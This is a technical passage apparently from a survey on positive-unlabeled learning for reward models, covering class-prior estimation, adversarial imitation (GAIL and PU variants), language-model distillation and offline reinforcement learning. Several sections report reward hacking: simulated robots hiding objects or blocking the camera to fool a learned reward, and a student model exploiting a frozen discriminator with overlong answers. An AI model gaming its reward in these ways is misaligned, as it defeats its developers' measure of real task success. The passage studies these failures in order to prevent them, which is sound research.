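The developer can also use the verified failures to test the assumptions behind the correction. In the first example, the corrected risk implies that the model accepts 15 percent of failures. If it accepts 8 of 20 verified failures, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer should suspect that the value of α, the SCAR assumption or the sampling scheme is wrong.

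Both uses require the verified failures to be typical of all failures, which is hard to arrange. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) offers a method for cases where the verified failures cover only a small part of all bad behavior. Hsieh and colleagues note that such a partial collection is often much easier to obtain than a representative one.

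## Estimating how much unlabeled behavior is good

The corrected risk subtracts the loss that hidden successes contribute to the unlabeled pool, so the developer has to supply the class prior α, the fraction of the pool that is successes. Known successes and an unlabeled pool don't determine α on their own. The developer can estimate it by assuming something about what failures look like, or by watching a random sample of the pool and counting the successes.

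### What a wrong prior does to the reward

Let α′ be the value the developer assumes. With the logistic loss, trajectories with features x and score t contribute

f(x) · log(1 + e^t) − α′ · f₊(x) · t

to the corrected risk. This is smallest when the model's output, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), equals α′·f₊(x)/f(x), which by Bayes' rule is (α′/α)·q(x). Where that product exceeds 1, raising t always lowers the risk, so training pushes the output to 1.

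Suppose the true α, the fraction of unlabeled behavior that is good, is 0.4. A developer who assumes 0.2 gets a reward model that gives clear successes a score of 0.5 and halves every other score too. This is harmless unless the reward is weighed against something else, such as a penalty for motor wear, or the developer gives reward only for scores above 0.5. In the second case, the agent gets no reward at all.

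Assuming 0.8 does more damage, because every trajectory with q(x) of at least 0.5 scores 1. As with the sigmoid loss, the agent then prefers a hidden placement that succeeds half the time to an open lift that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

The non-negative estimator doesn't prevent this. Suppose every outcome is visible and the network gives successes 0.999. With α′ = 0.8, as long as failures score less than 0.99, their estimated error is negative and the estimator replaces it with zero. The objective then does nothing to lower the failures' scores, and an agent can find and exploit those failures.

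*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong priors on a model that writes X-ray reports. The researchers trained the model on pairs of reports that differ in whether they mention a finding, and treated findings missing from the original report as unlabeled. In one experiment, half the X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the researchers deleted a fifth of the mentions. With the correct α of 0.5, the model reported 76 percent of the cases with fluid, compared with 69 percent without any correction. With α′ = 0.4, it again reported only 69 percent. The formula predicts this, because 40 percent of the reports still mentioned the fluid, so a prior of 0.4 implies that no report left it out. With α′ = 0.6, the model reported 81 percent, and the share of fluid-free X-rays it got right fell only from 95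 to 93 percent.

The paper's appendix concludes that a slightly high guess is better, but its main text, discussing real reports, calls a low guess the safe strategy. A low guess is usually safer for a reward that an agent will maximize, because under the logistic loss it only rescales the reward.

### Why many values of α fit the same data

If α is 0.4, a claim that it is 0.2 fits the data equally well, provided a quarter of the supposed failures look exactly like successes. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general form. For any δ from 0 up to α,

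f = (α − δ) · f₊ + (1 − α + δ) · f₋′,

where f₋′ mixes the true failures with a portion δ of successes. Without verified failures, no amount of data rules this out. Every value from 0 to some maximum α* fits, as Zeiberg and colleagues note.

The usual remedy is to assume that the true proportion of successes is the maximum. This is correct if the failures' distribution cannot be written as a mixture of the successes' distribution and another distribution, a condition called irreducibility. It can hold even when successes and failures occupy the same range. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the successes vary at least as much as the failures. The ratio of successes to failures then grows without limit in one tail. But few trajectories fall far out in that tail, and under irreducibility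 alone an estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly. Many methods therefore assume that some region, called an anchor set, contains some successes and no failures.

*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out that the data can't directly test either condition. If the condition fails, the formula in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives the value that an ideal estimator would find:

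α* = α + (1 − α) · κ,

where κ is the largest part of the failures' distribution that could pass for successes. By Bayes' rule, this equals α divided by the highest success probability anywhere in the data. If the arm always hides the cup and q(x) never exceeds 0.7, a true α of 0.4 looks like 0.57.

This error does little harm within one task. Using α* in the corrected risk gives a reward of q(x) divided by its maximum, so no reward reaches the cap and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The error matters more across tasks, because a 70 percent chance of success seen through a bad camera gets the same reward as certain success seen through a good one.

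### Trajectories that start the same way

Successful and failed robot trajectories often start the same way. Suppose a robot is trying to put a cup on a shelf, and a reward model scores single video frames, counting a frame as good if it comes from a successful trajectory. For the first two thirds of every trajectory, the robot reaches for the cup, and successes and failures look alike. In the last third, the frames show whether the cup is on the shelf.

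The shared opening doesn't distort the estimate of α. Opening frames are equally common among successes and in the pool, so the ratio f(x)/f₊(x) is 1 there. The ending frames, with the cup on the shelf, serve as the anchor set. They make up a third of the successes' frames and 13.3 percent of the pool's, so the ratio there is 0.4, which is α.

If the recordings stop before the ending, the ratio is 1 everywhere and an ideal estimator returns α = 1. This can easily happen with a reward model that judges unfinished attempts. A milder problem arises when some robots put the cup on the shelf and then knock it off. If a tenth of the closing frames of failed attempts show the cup on the shelf, the estimate rises to 0.46.

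### Four estimators on one pool

We can compare the estimators on a pool of 1,000 trajectories, with 200 clear successes, 400 clear failures and 400 trajectories in which the arm hides the cup. Half of those 400 hidden-cup trajectories are successes, so the true α is again 0.4 and half of all successes are clear.

Elkan and Noto train the naive classifier and average its scores over held-out labeled successes. An example that is certain to be a success should score c, so they use the average as an estimate of c and divide the labeled share of the pool by it to get α. Their derivation sets q(x) to 1 for every labeled example, because labeled examples are known to be good. But q(x) depends only on the features, so a labeled success with a hidden cup still has q(x) = 0.5. With c = 0.25, half the labeled successes score 0.25 and the other half 0.125. The average is about 0.19, and the estimate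 of α is 0.1/0.1875, or 0.53. Using the highest score as the estimate of c would give the correct α of 0.4 here, but Elkan and Noto advise against it because it relies on a single noisy prediction.

Distribution matching scales the successes' density, f₊, by a factor θ and picks the θ that brings it closest to the pool's density. At the true θ, θ·f₊ matches the pool among clear successes but is lower than the pool among hidden cups, where the pool also contains failures. Ordinary distance measures penalize that shortfall, so they favor a larger θ. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016) prove in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a broad family of these measures overestimates α whenever the classes overlap. One member, the Pearson divergence, is equivalent to Elkan and Noto's average and also gives 0.53.

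At θ = 0.53, the scaled density predicts 267 clear successes in a pool that has 200. Du Plessis and his coauthors give any such excess an infinite penalty, which returns the estimate to 0.4. Their fastest version places a bell-shaped bump on every data point and measures how far the scaled successes exceed the pool under each bump. It then subtracts θ from a sum of the squared excesses and minimizes the result, so θ grows until the added excess outweighs the gain from a larger θ.

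Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, work with what remains after subtraction:

1. Guess a prior α′, subtract α′ times the successes' distribution from the pool's, and rescale the remainder. If the guess is right, this is the distribution of failures.
2. Measure how far the remainder is from the nearest genuine distribution. The method represents distributions by average similarities between data points (a kernel embedding), so this step only takes a standard quadratic program.
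3. Raise α′ until the distance, or its slope, passes a threshold.

A guess of 0.3 leaves 50 clear successes in the remainder, which is possible, but a guess of 0.5 leaves −50, which is impossible. With unlimited data, the distance is zero for guesses up to the true value and rises beyond it. The proof requires a smooth function, a softer version of the anchor set, that is near its minimum on failures and clearly higher on successes.

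Garg and colleagues let a neural network find the pure region. Their best-bin estimator works as follows:

1. Train a network to tell known successes from the pool, and score held-out examples of both.
2. For each threshold, divide the fraction of the pool that scores above it by the fraction of known successes that does.
3. Choose the threshold with the smallest ratio after adding a margin for sampling error, and return the ratio.

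A threshold that accepts only clear successes gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and one that also accepts the hidden cups gives 0.6/1 = 0.6. The margin keeps the method from choosing a threshold that only a few examples pass. Failures that pass the threshold raise the estimate. If the network accepts half of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, the ratio is 0.46.

The full method alternates between making this estimate and running the group's memorization-resistant training, which sets aside the estimated fraction of the pool. It needs some ordinary training first because early estimates are often close to 1, and using them would discard nearly the whole pool.

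### When SCAR fails

Kumagai and colleagues show that selection bias changes the density of the labeled successes from f₊(x) to e(x)·f₊(x)/c. This affects all four methods, because they all compare the labeled successes with the pool. Penalized matching, the kernel method and the best bin all estimate the smallest ratio of the pool's density to the labeled successes' density, so with unlimited data they converge to αc divided by the largest value of e(x)q(x).

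The table shows the estimates for the same pool when a technician divides 100 labels differently between clear and hidden successes. The true α is 0.40 in every row.

| Labels on clear / hidden successes | Held-out average | Penalized matching, kernel method, best bin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 (SCAR) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The case in the second row is probably the most common in practice. Bekker and Davis mention that the severity of a patient's symptoms affects whether the patient sees a doctor, so diagnosed cases overrepresent the obvious ones. The three methods in the last column agree in every row, so their agreement isn't evidence for SCAR. In the earlier example of two routes to the shelf, where α is 0.825, these three methods would give 0.73 and the held-out average would give 0.88.

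Knowing the true α doesn't fix the reward either. In the second row, the corrected risk with α = 0.4 gives hidden cups a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

### How accurate the estimators are

Zeiberg and colleagues compared six estimators on 40 datasets with randomly chosen labels. The kernel method had an average error of 0.13, and Elkan and Noto's estimator averaged 0.15. Penalized matching, which is correct in theory, had the largest error at 0.39, though it was run with default settings. Their own method had the smallest, at 0.10. It repeatedly picks a known positive and removes the nearest unlabeled example from the pool. The distance between the two jumps once the hidden positives run out, and a neural network trained on simulated data locates the jump. Every method was off by more than 0.3 on a dataset of abalone measurements.

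Even an error of 0.13 is large for a reward. If an α of 0.4 is estimated as 0.53, everything with a success probability above 0.75 scores 1.

Garg and colleagues tested images and text with a true α of 0.5 and measured these average errors:

| Task | Full method | Best bin alone | Elkan and Noto | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups of classes | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
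| Dogs vs. cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 vs. 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Movie reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.120 | – |

The full method is the best choice here for high-dimensional data such as video. It was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the networks behind the two middle columns. But a person can tell almost all of these images apart, so a pure region probably exists, and the labels satisfied SCAR by design. The error also depends on the network. With a simpler one, the full method's error on the CIFAR-10 task was 0.225.

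Recent work mostly takes α as given. The 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares 17 PU classifiers but does not cover estimating α. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes α is known and refers readers who don't know it to estimators from 2015 to 2021. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) returns to penalized matching to avoid overestimating α. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) instead assumes a form for the ratio of the two densities. In simulations with nonlinear ratios, its model estimated α much better than a linear version, but a developer would have trouble justifying any such form for raw video.

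### Counting by hand

A developer can avoid these assumptions by drawing 100 unlabeled trajectories at random and having someone judge them. If 33 are good, the usual 95 percent interval is

0.33 ± 1.96 · √(0.33 · 0.67/100),

or about 24 to 42 percent. With two-sample data, that is the interval for α. In a single pool the developer has to add back the labeled successes. For the running example this gives (100 + 0.33 × 900)/1,000, or about 0.40, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.48. That is narrow enough to reject both the 0.53 that averaging gives in the first row of the SCAR table and the 0.25 that the other methods give in the second.

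Watching 100 thirty-second videos takes 50 minutes, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many videos. The method also needs more trajectories when successes are rare. Estimating α to within a fifth of its value takes about 200 trajectories if a third of the pool is good, but about 4,700 if only 2 percent is. Labels are harder to collect when the judges must be experts. Kobayashi and colleagues enrolled four radiologists to review 332 X-rays, and only two of them contributed more than five annotations.

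The judge also needs better evidence than the reward model has. If the only record is the video in which the arm hides the cup, the judge cannot tell whether 400 of the 1,000 example trajectories are good, and even auditing every trajectory in the pool only narrows α to between 0.2 and 0.6. A second camera or a note of where the cup ended up would resolve those 400 cases.

Besides an estimate of α, an audit produces labeled failures. The 67 failures are a random sample of all failures in the pool, so a developer can combine them with PU learning. They are also nearly enough, by Niu and colleagues' bounds, for ordinary training to match PU learning in the running example.

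The 33 hidden successes can be used to check SCAR. If the technician labeled 90 quick successes and 10 slow ones, and the pool originally had equal numbers of both, an audit should find about 12 quick successes and 21 slow ones. Kobayashi and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 500 X-rays that five radiologists had judged. For an enlarged heart, the cases mentioned in reports differed detectably from the omitted cases, and the PU correction recovered no more of the omitted cases than uncorrected training did. For two other findings the test detected no difference, although there were only 20 omitted cases of fluid around the lungs.

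Their data also show how much an audit's result depends on its sample and judges. In the review of 332 X-rays, at least one of the two radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 7 percent of the cases where the report didn't mention one. In the set of 500, the reports missed an enlarged heart that a majority of five radiologists saw in 102 cases, so the share was at least 20 percent. The researchers had balanced the first sample by age, sex and whether the report mentioned fluid, so it wasn't random.

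An audit also goes out of date when the pool of unlabeled behavior changes, for example because the behavior comes from an agent that is still learning.

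## Agents trained to match demonstrations

An agent that learns by imitation produces its own unlabeled pool of behavior, and the share of good behavior in that pool rises as training succeeds. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. It labels everything the agent does "bad" throughout training, even when the agent succeeds.

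GAIL borrows its structure from image generation, where one network produces pictures and a second network learns to tell them from photographs. The agent takes the place of the picture generator, and the demonstrations take the place of the photographs. Orsini and colleagues describe the training as a loop:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, and a buffer stores what happened.
2. The discriminator D trains on demonstrations labeled 1 and the agent's behavior labeled 0.
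3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, with a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

The discriminator maximizes

E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))],

where s is a state, and the usual reward is −log(1 − D(s)). (Ho and Ermon's version also gives the discriminator the action taken in each state.) The agent earns more by reaching states that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Simply copying the expert's recorded actions is less reliable, because small errors add up over an episode.

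### As the agent improves

Suppose every outcome is visible and the demonstrations are typical of the agent's successes. With equal weights, the ideal discriminator then gives a clear success a score of 1/(1 + α) and a failure a score of 0. The last two columns show how well the discriminator can tell the agent from the expert from success and failure alone.

| Share of successes α | Score of a clear success | Accuracy | Log loss |
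|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 75% | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 55% | 0.66 |

The falling score does little harm by itself, because successes still score above failures. The rising loss is more serious. The discriminator could reduce it to zero by using any other reliable difference between the two sets of recordings, such as the lighting. Doing so would reduce the loss about four times as much at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.1. Once the discriminator relies on such a difference, it scores all of the agent's states near 0, and the reward no longer separates success from failure.

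In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used GAIL to train a simulated robot arm on 100 human demonstrations of lifting a red cube. GAIL handled the basic task but did poorly once the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 held-out ones below 0.5, misclassifying the expert's behavior as the agent's.

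The researchers argue that general-purpose regularization can't prevent this, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to determine whether the robot has lifted the right one. To test the extreme case, they gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On the basic task, agents still earned about half as much reward as with the researchers' own method, presumably because the policy also trained on the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, the agents learned almost nothing.

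Their method, TRAIL, adds two safeguards to GAIL. First, it ends an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row, so successful endings rarely enter the agent's data and α stays low. Second, it checks the discriminator on the first ten frames of each episode, before the robot has done anything relevant. If the discriminator classifies these frames at least as well as chance, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training on them to make it unlearn the irrelevant features it was using.

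With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for GAIL with early stopping alone. TRAIL also needed random distortions of the training images, and scored about 10 without them. The method depends on the developer finding frames that contain no information about the task. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the opening-frame check to recorded data.

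### Leaving the agent's behavior unlabeled

TRAIL limits the damage but still labels the agent's successes "bad". Xu and Denil change the labels instead. They treat the demonstrations as known successes and the agent's behavior as an unlabeled mixture, and they train the discriminator with the non-negative estimator. It minimizes

−α · E_expert[log D] + max{−β, α · E_expert[log(1 − D)] − E_agent[log(1 − D)]},

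where β is the tolerance for a negative estimate. Anyone implementing the method should work from the published version of 2020. The 2019 preprint by Xu and Denil swaps the expert's and the agent's data inside the maximum, and it prescribes the same update whether or not the estimate is too low.

With the correct α, the ideal discriminator outputs the success probability q, so a clear success scores 1 throughout training. But the correct α changes as the agent improves. Xu and Denil point this out, but they used a fixed value, which they tuned like any other setting. Suppose a developer assumes that α is 0.5. When only 10 percent of the agent's behavior is good, the ideal discriminator gives the top score to every state with q of at least 0.2. When 90 percent is good, a clear success scores 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, hardly better than under GAIL. Under the objective, the discriminator should now accept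 only part of the good behavior, and the preprint notes that the classifier's inductive bias (its tendency to generalize in certain ways) determines which part.

The buffer reduces the change because it also holds old behavior. If an agent's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 90 percent and the buffer keeps everything, successes make up only 45 percent of it at the end. Xu and Denil suggest a running estimate of α as future work. The estimate would have to account for selection bias, since an expert's demonstrations are rarely typical of the agent's successes.

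Xu and Denil also kept the reward −log(1 − D), which is a poor fit for their discriminator. When D equals q, the reward for a clear success grows without limit as D approaches 1, reaching 4.6 at D = 0.99. An open lift that succeeds 30 percent of the time then averages 1.38, more than the 1.20 for a hidden placement that succeeds 70 percent of the time. Using D itself as the reward would avoid this error.

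### Xu and Denil's experiments

Xu and Denil tested their method in simulation, where a two-legged walker had to move forward and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. They collected 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, all from policies trained on the true reward. The discriminators took camera images as input. They compared the original GAIL, GAIL with randomly altered images, and their own method with and without the non-negative floor, running each five times.

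On the walking task, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and its policy failed to learn. The non-negative PU method nearly matched the expert and learned much faster than GAIL with altered images. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU method's peak performance there was well above GAIL's but short of the best possible. The PU agents eventually leveled off and declined on both lifting and stacking. Xu and Denil suspect that the constantly changing data caused this.

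For lifting, both the GAIL and PU discriminators correctly gave scores near 0 to failures they had not trained on. As training went on, however, GAIL's scores for held-out demonstrations fell, while its scores for the training demonstrations stayed high. The PU discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both sets.

The PU discriminator also accepted a growing share of the agent's behavior, ending close to the assumed prior of 0.5. Xu and Denil present this as a correct approximation of the prior, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeded, because the ideal discriminator's average score over the pool equals the assumed prior for any true share at or above that prior.

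In tests of different priors, low values made the discriminator reject everything and high values made it accept everything. A prior of 0.5 gave both the best discriminator and the best policy, but the paper cautions that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. Finding it by testing different values also requires known failures or the true reward, and developers usually use imitation because they have neither.

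In another test, the objects around the target were cubes in the demonstrations and longer blocks where the agent practiced. People barely notice this difference, but it identifies the source of every image. The PU method still outperformed GAIL, which the basic PU theory doesn't predict. No demonstration looks like anything the agent could produce, so without the non-negative floor the ideal discriminator would score all of the agent's behavior 0. With the floor, a network that accepts every demonstration but less than half of the pool gets a negative error estimate, and training then pushes it to accept more of the pool.

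### Withholding rewards that can't be trusted

Xu and Denil found another use for PU learning in reward models trained on states with known rewards. Such a model is reliable near its training data, but an agent can wander far away and find states that the model overrates. They therefore trained a discriminator to recognize where the model is reliable. The states with known rewards are its positive examples, and the agent's states are unlabeled. "Good" here means that the predicted reward can be trusted, so even a failed attempt can be a positive example. The agent receives

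the predicted reward r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The predicted rewards must not be negative, or the agent could gain by reaching states where the model is unreliable.

The training data came from policies at every stage between random and expert, again with 50 trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Agents trained on the plain reward model learned to exploit it. The walker struck a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object, moved its gripper out of the camera's view and still received a high reward. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The PU discriminator cut off the reward in each case.

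On lifting, only the non-negative PU version performed as well as training on the true reward. On stacking, it reached the best possible performance, while with a discriminator that labeled all of the agent's states "unreliable", performance improved early and then declined. On lifting, that discriminator made the total reward too low, whereas the plain model made it too high. The PU version had the smallest error, again with a prior of 0.5. However, it also gives no reward for a new kind of success that looks unlike the states with known rewards.

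### The case for the label "agent"

One can defend GAIL by arguing that its labels are always correct, because the label 0 means only that the agent produced the state. The ideal discriminator's score, f₊/(f₊ + f), depends only on how common a state is in the demonstrations (f₊) and in the agent's behavior (f). The discriminator therefore estimates a ratio of densities, not success, so the developer needs neither α nor the SCAR assumption.

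On this view, the reward must change during training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a teacher language model gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, while a student model does the reverse. If the reward is the logarithm of the density ratio, A's reward is 2.77 higher than B's, so the student shifts toward A. The difference shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher's proportions. If the student overshoots and gives A 90 percent of the time, B's reward is 0.81 higher than A's, which pulls the student back. A fixed reward favoring A would keep pushing the student toward A even after it passed 80 percent.

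When the agent matches the expert exactly, the discriminator's output D is 1/2 everywhere and every state earns the same reward. The drop from 0.91 to 0.53 in the score of a clear success is then a sign of progress. Orsini and colleagues list two results that support this. When all episodes have the same length and the discriminator is optimal, the reward −log(1 − D) minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The reward log D − log(1 − D) minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes doing something the expert never does much more than failing to do something the expert does.

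The reply also applies to the problem of irrelevant features. With unlimited demonstrations, the extra blocks in Żołna and colleagues' experiment would have the same distribution of positions in both sets of recordings, so they would not affect the density ratio. Memorization would then result from too little data, and regularization or more demonstrations would fix it. One of their tests supports this. When the agent's training episodes started from the block positions in the demonstrations, GAIL with early stopping did much better, although the agent's behavior was still labeled 0.

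### Resembling the expert or succeeding

The disagreement comes down to whether the developer wants the agent to act like the expert or to succeed at the task. These aims conflict if, for example, the robot finds a route to the shelf that always works but the expert never uses.

In theory, PU learning doesn't reward the new route either, even if the route succeeds. With unlimited data, PU learning and GAIL differ only in how they convert the ratio f₊/f into a score. For the ideal GAIL discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals f₊/f. The ideal PU discriminator with an assumed prior α′ outputs α′ · f₊/f, capped at 1. Both are 0 for a route that no demonstration uses. When the agent matches the expert exactly, the PU discriminator outputs α′ everywhere, just as GAIL's outputs 1/2.

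A real network may still accept the new route because it ends like the demonstrations, with a cup on the shelf. GAIL's network can generalize this way too, but the longer it trains on the agent's successes as negatives, the more likely it is to reject them. The lifting experiments fit this explanation, since both discriminators recognized held-out failures but scored held-out demonstrations differently. Xu and Denil's results are therefore better evidence that the PU loss resists memorization than that it detects success.

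### The comparison across ten control tasks

In their study of more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways to regularize a discriminator, including the PU loss. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, did nearly as well. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference.

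The PU loss beat spectral normalization on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, but it did not perform best overall. It was also harder to tune, working best when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. Spectral normalization was much less sensitive to this setting. The PU loss therefore did worse in the overall comparison partly because the discriminator's learning rates were too high.

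A prior of 0.7 worked well on most tasks, but it was the highest of the three values they tried, so the best value may be higher. Their results on the non-negative floor conflict with Xu and Denil's. Removing the floor from the PU loss helped a lot on the tasks with the simulated hand but hurt on the walking and running tasks. So the floor can't explain why the PU loss did well on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

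The people giving demonstrations also paused sometimes, perhaps to think, and ended a recording when they considered the task done, whereas the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. An agent may be unable to match such recordings exactly, so training may never reach the end point where D is 1/2 everywhere. That could be why the PU loss helped, but Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two environments. Their tasks also used numerical state readings, while Xu and Denil's discriminators worked from images, which contain many more irrelevant details to memorize.

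### When the demonstrations are the mixed set

Demonstrations can also include failures, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammering recordings did. The PU loss doesn't help with this, because it still treats every demonstration as good. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) propose UID, a method that reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled pool and taking the known examples from the agent's behavior.

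Early in training the agent performs badly, so the demonstrations that resemble its behavior are probably the poor ones. UID assumes that a fixed share of the demonstrations matches the agent's behavior and subtracts that share's contribution from the discriminator's loss. The agent then earns more reward for resembling the remaining demonstrations.

On a simulated four-legged robot, UID stayed clearly ahead of GAIL as the share of optimal demonstrations fell from a half to a sixth. UID also did best of five methods on a task in which a robot arm fits a nut onto a peg. The ten demonstrations for that task came from people, and only three counted as optimal. Xu and Denil's approach did about as well as GAIL on mixed demonstrations, and sometimes worse.

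In theory, UID's objective is best satisfied when the agent reproduces the whole mixture of demonstrations, including the poor ones. Any advantage must come from imitating the good demonstrations first, and in principle an agent that trains long enough would lose it. Consistent with this, the discriminator became less accurate at recognizing optimal demonstrations as training went on.

### Language models trained against a discriminator

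Since 2025, researchers have used the GAIL loop to train language models. A small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher using only the teacher's text, because the developer can't see the probabilities behind it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version generative adversarial distillation (GAD). For each prompt, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student's score is its reward. Every student answer is therefore a pseudo-negative, even when it is good.

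Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as demonstrations for student models. GPT-4o then graded the students' answers against its own reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. The table shows the results on held-out prompts from the same collection, where the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
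|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD more than half the time and the alternative less than 30 percent of the time. But the largest student wrote longer answers than its teacher, averaging 439 tokens (word fragments), compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training.

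As with robots, a discriminator gives poor feedback when it can separate the two sources too easily. Ye and colleagues first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers and train the discriminator on the same prompts. Skipping this step for the 7-billion-parameter student lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping it for the discriminator lowered the score to 49.0. A larger discriminator didn't help.

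The strongest evidence for updating the reward during training comes from a test with a frozen discriminator. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the fine-tuned student's answers and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such behavior over thousands of steps. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states a general requirement that feedback apply to the current student's answers, which a frozen discriminator has not been trained on.

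GAD compares eight answers to the same prompt, subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any constant that depends on the class prior, so the overall level of the scores can drift without affecting training. But as the real differences between answers shrink near the intended end point, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies whatever differences remain, including noise and style.

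To keep the discriminator from reacting too strongly to the latest version of the student, Ma and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. The student still trains only on fresh answers. In their example, if recent versions of the student gave answers A and B equally often, A's advantage falls from 2.77 to 2.01. In tests with two student models and three judging models, the method raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD.

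PU learning could also explain the gain. Earlier students were probably worse, so a pool of their answers contains fewer false negatives. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that robot discriminators did best with the largest buffers of past behavior. But the same result follows from the density-ratio view, in which older data make the estimate less noisy but somewhat more biased, so these experiments don't show which explanation is right.

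The discriminator could also still usually tell the students from the teacher. Over one training run with GAD, it scored the teacher's answer above the student's in 89 percent of comparisons on average. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the discriminator relied on quality or style.

*TAD* (2026) applies the approach to robots again, learning a reward from robot features to train a student policy on a teacher's recorded trajectories. The student starts from a different set of demonstrations, so the discriminator can tell the two apart early on without learning much about the task. The paper also describes ROPD, a method for language models that writes a grading rubric for each prompt based on contrasts between teacher and student answers. A good student answer can get full marks under a rubric, whereas GAD trains its discriminator to score that answer below the teacher's.

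## Zero rewards for unlabeled logs in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded behavior, so the unlabeled pool and the share of good behavior in it stay the same throughout training. Labeling this pool "bad" means giving every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, usually zero. The strongest evidence for treating unlabeled behavior as bad comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that agents trained this way often do about as well as agents trained on the true rewards, even when more than half of the unlabeled behavior is good.

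### What an unlabeled step still teaches

A log consists of transitions. Each one records a state s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r and the next state s′. Many offline methods use them to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would take next. A transition without a reward label is still useful, because it shows where the action led.

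Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 only for reaching a shelf. The labeled trajectories start in the middle of the room, and the unlabeled ones cover the 20 steps from the door to the middle, for which zero is the correct reward. Training carries value from the labeled trajectories back through these steps, so with γ = 0.99 the door has 82 percent of the value of the middle of the room. Without the unlabeled logs, a robot starting at the door would have no data to learn from.

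In offline learning, the Q-values of actions missing from the log are guesses, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value will favor guesses that are too high. An agent that could act would correct these errors by trying the actions. Offline methods instead rely on conservatism, which keeps the policy close to recorded behavior. Yu and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions the policy might choose and raises the values of recorded actions.

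### Reward bias against sampling error

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total reward V^π of the learned policy. Let V^β be the total reward of the average behavior in the combined data, labeled and unlabeled. With high probability,

V^π ≥ V^β − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

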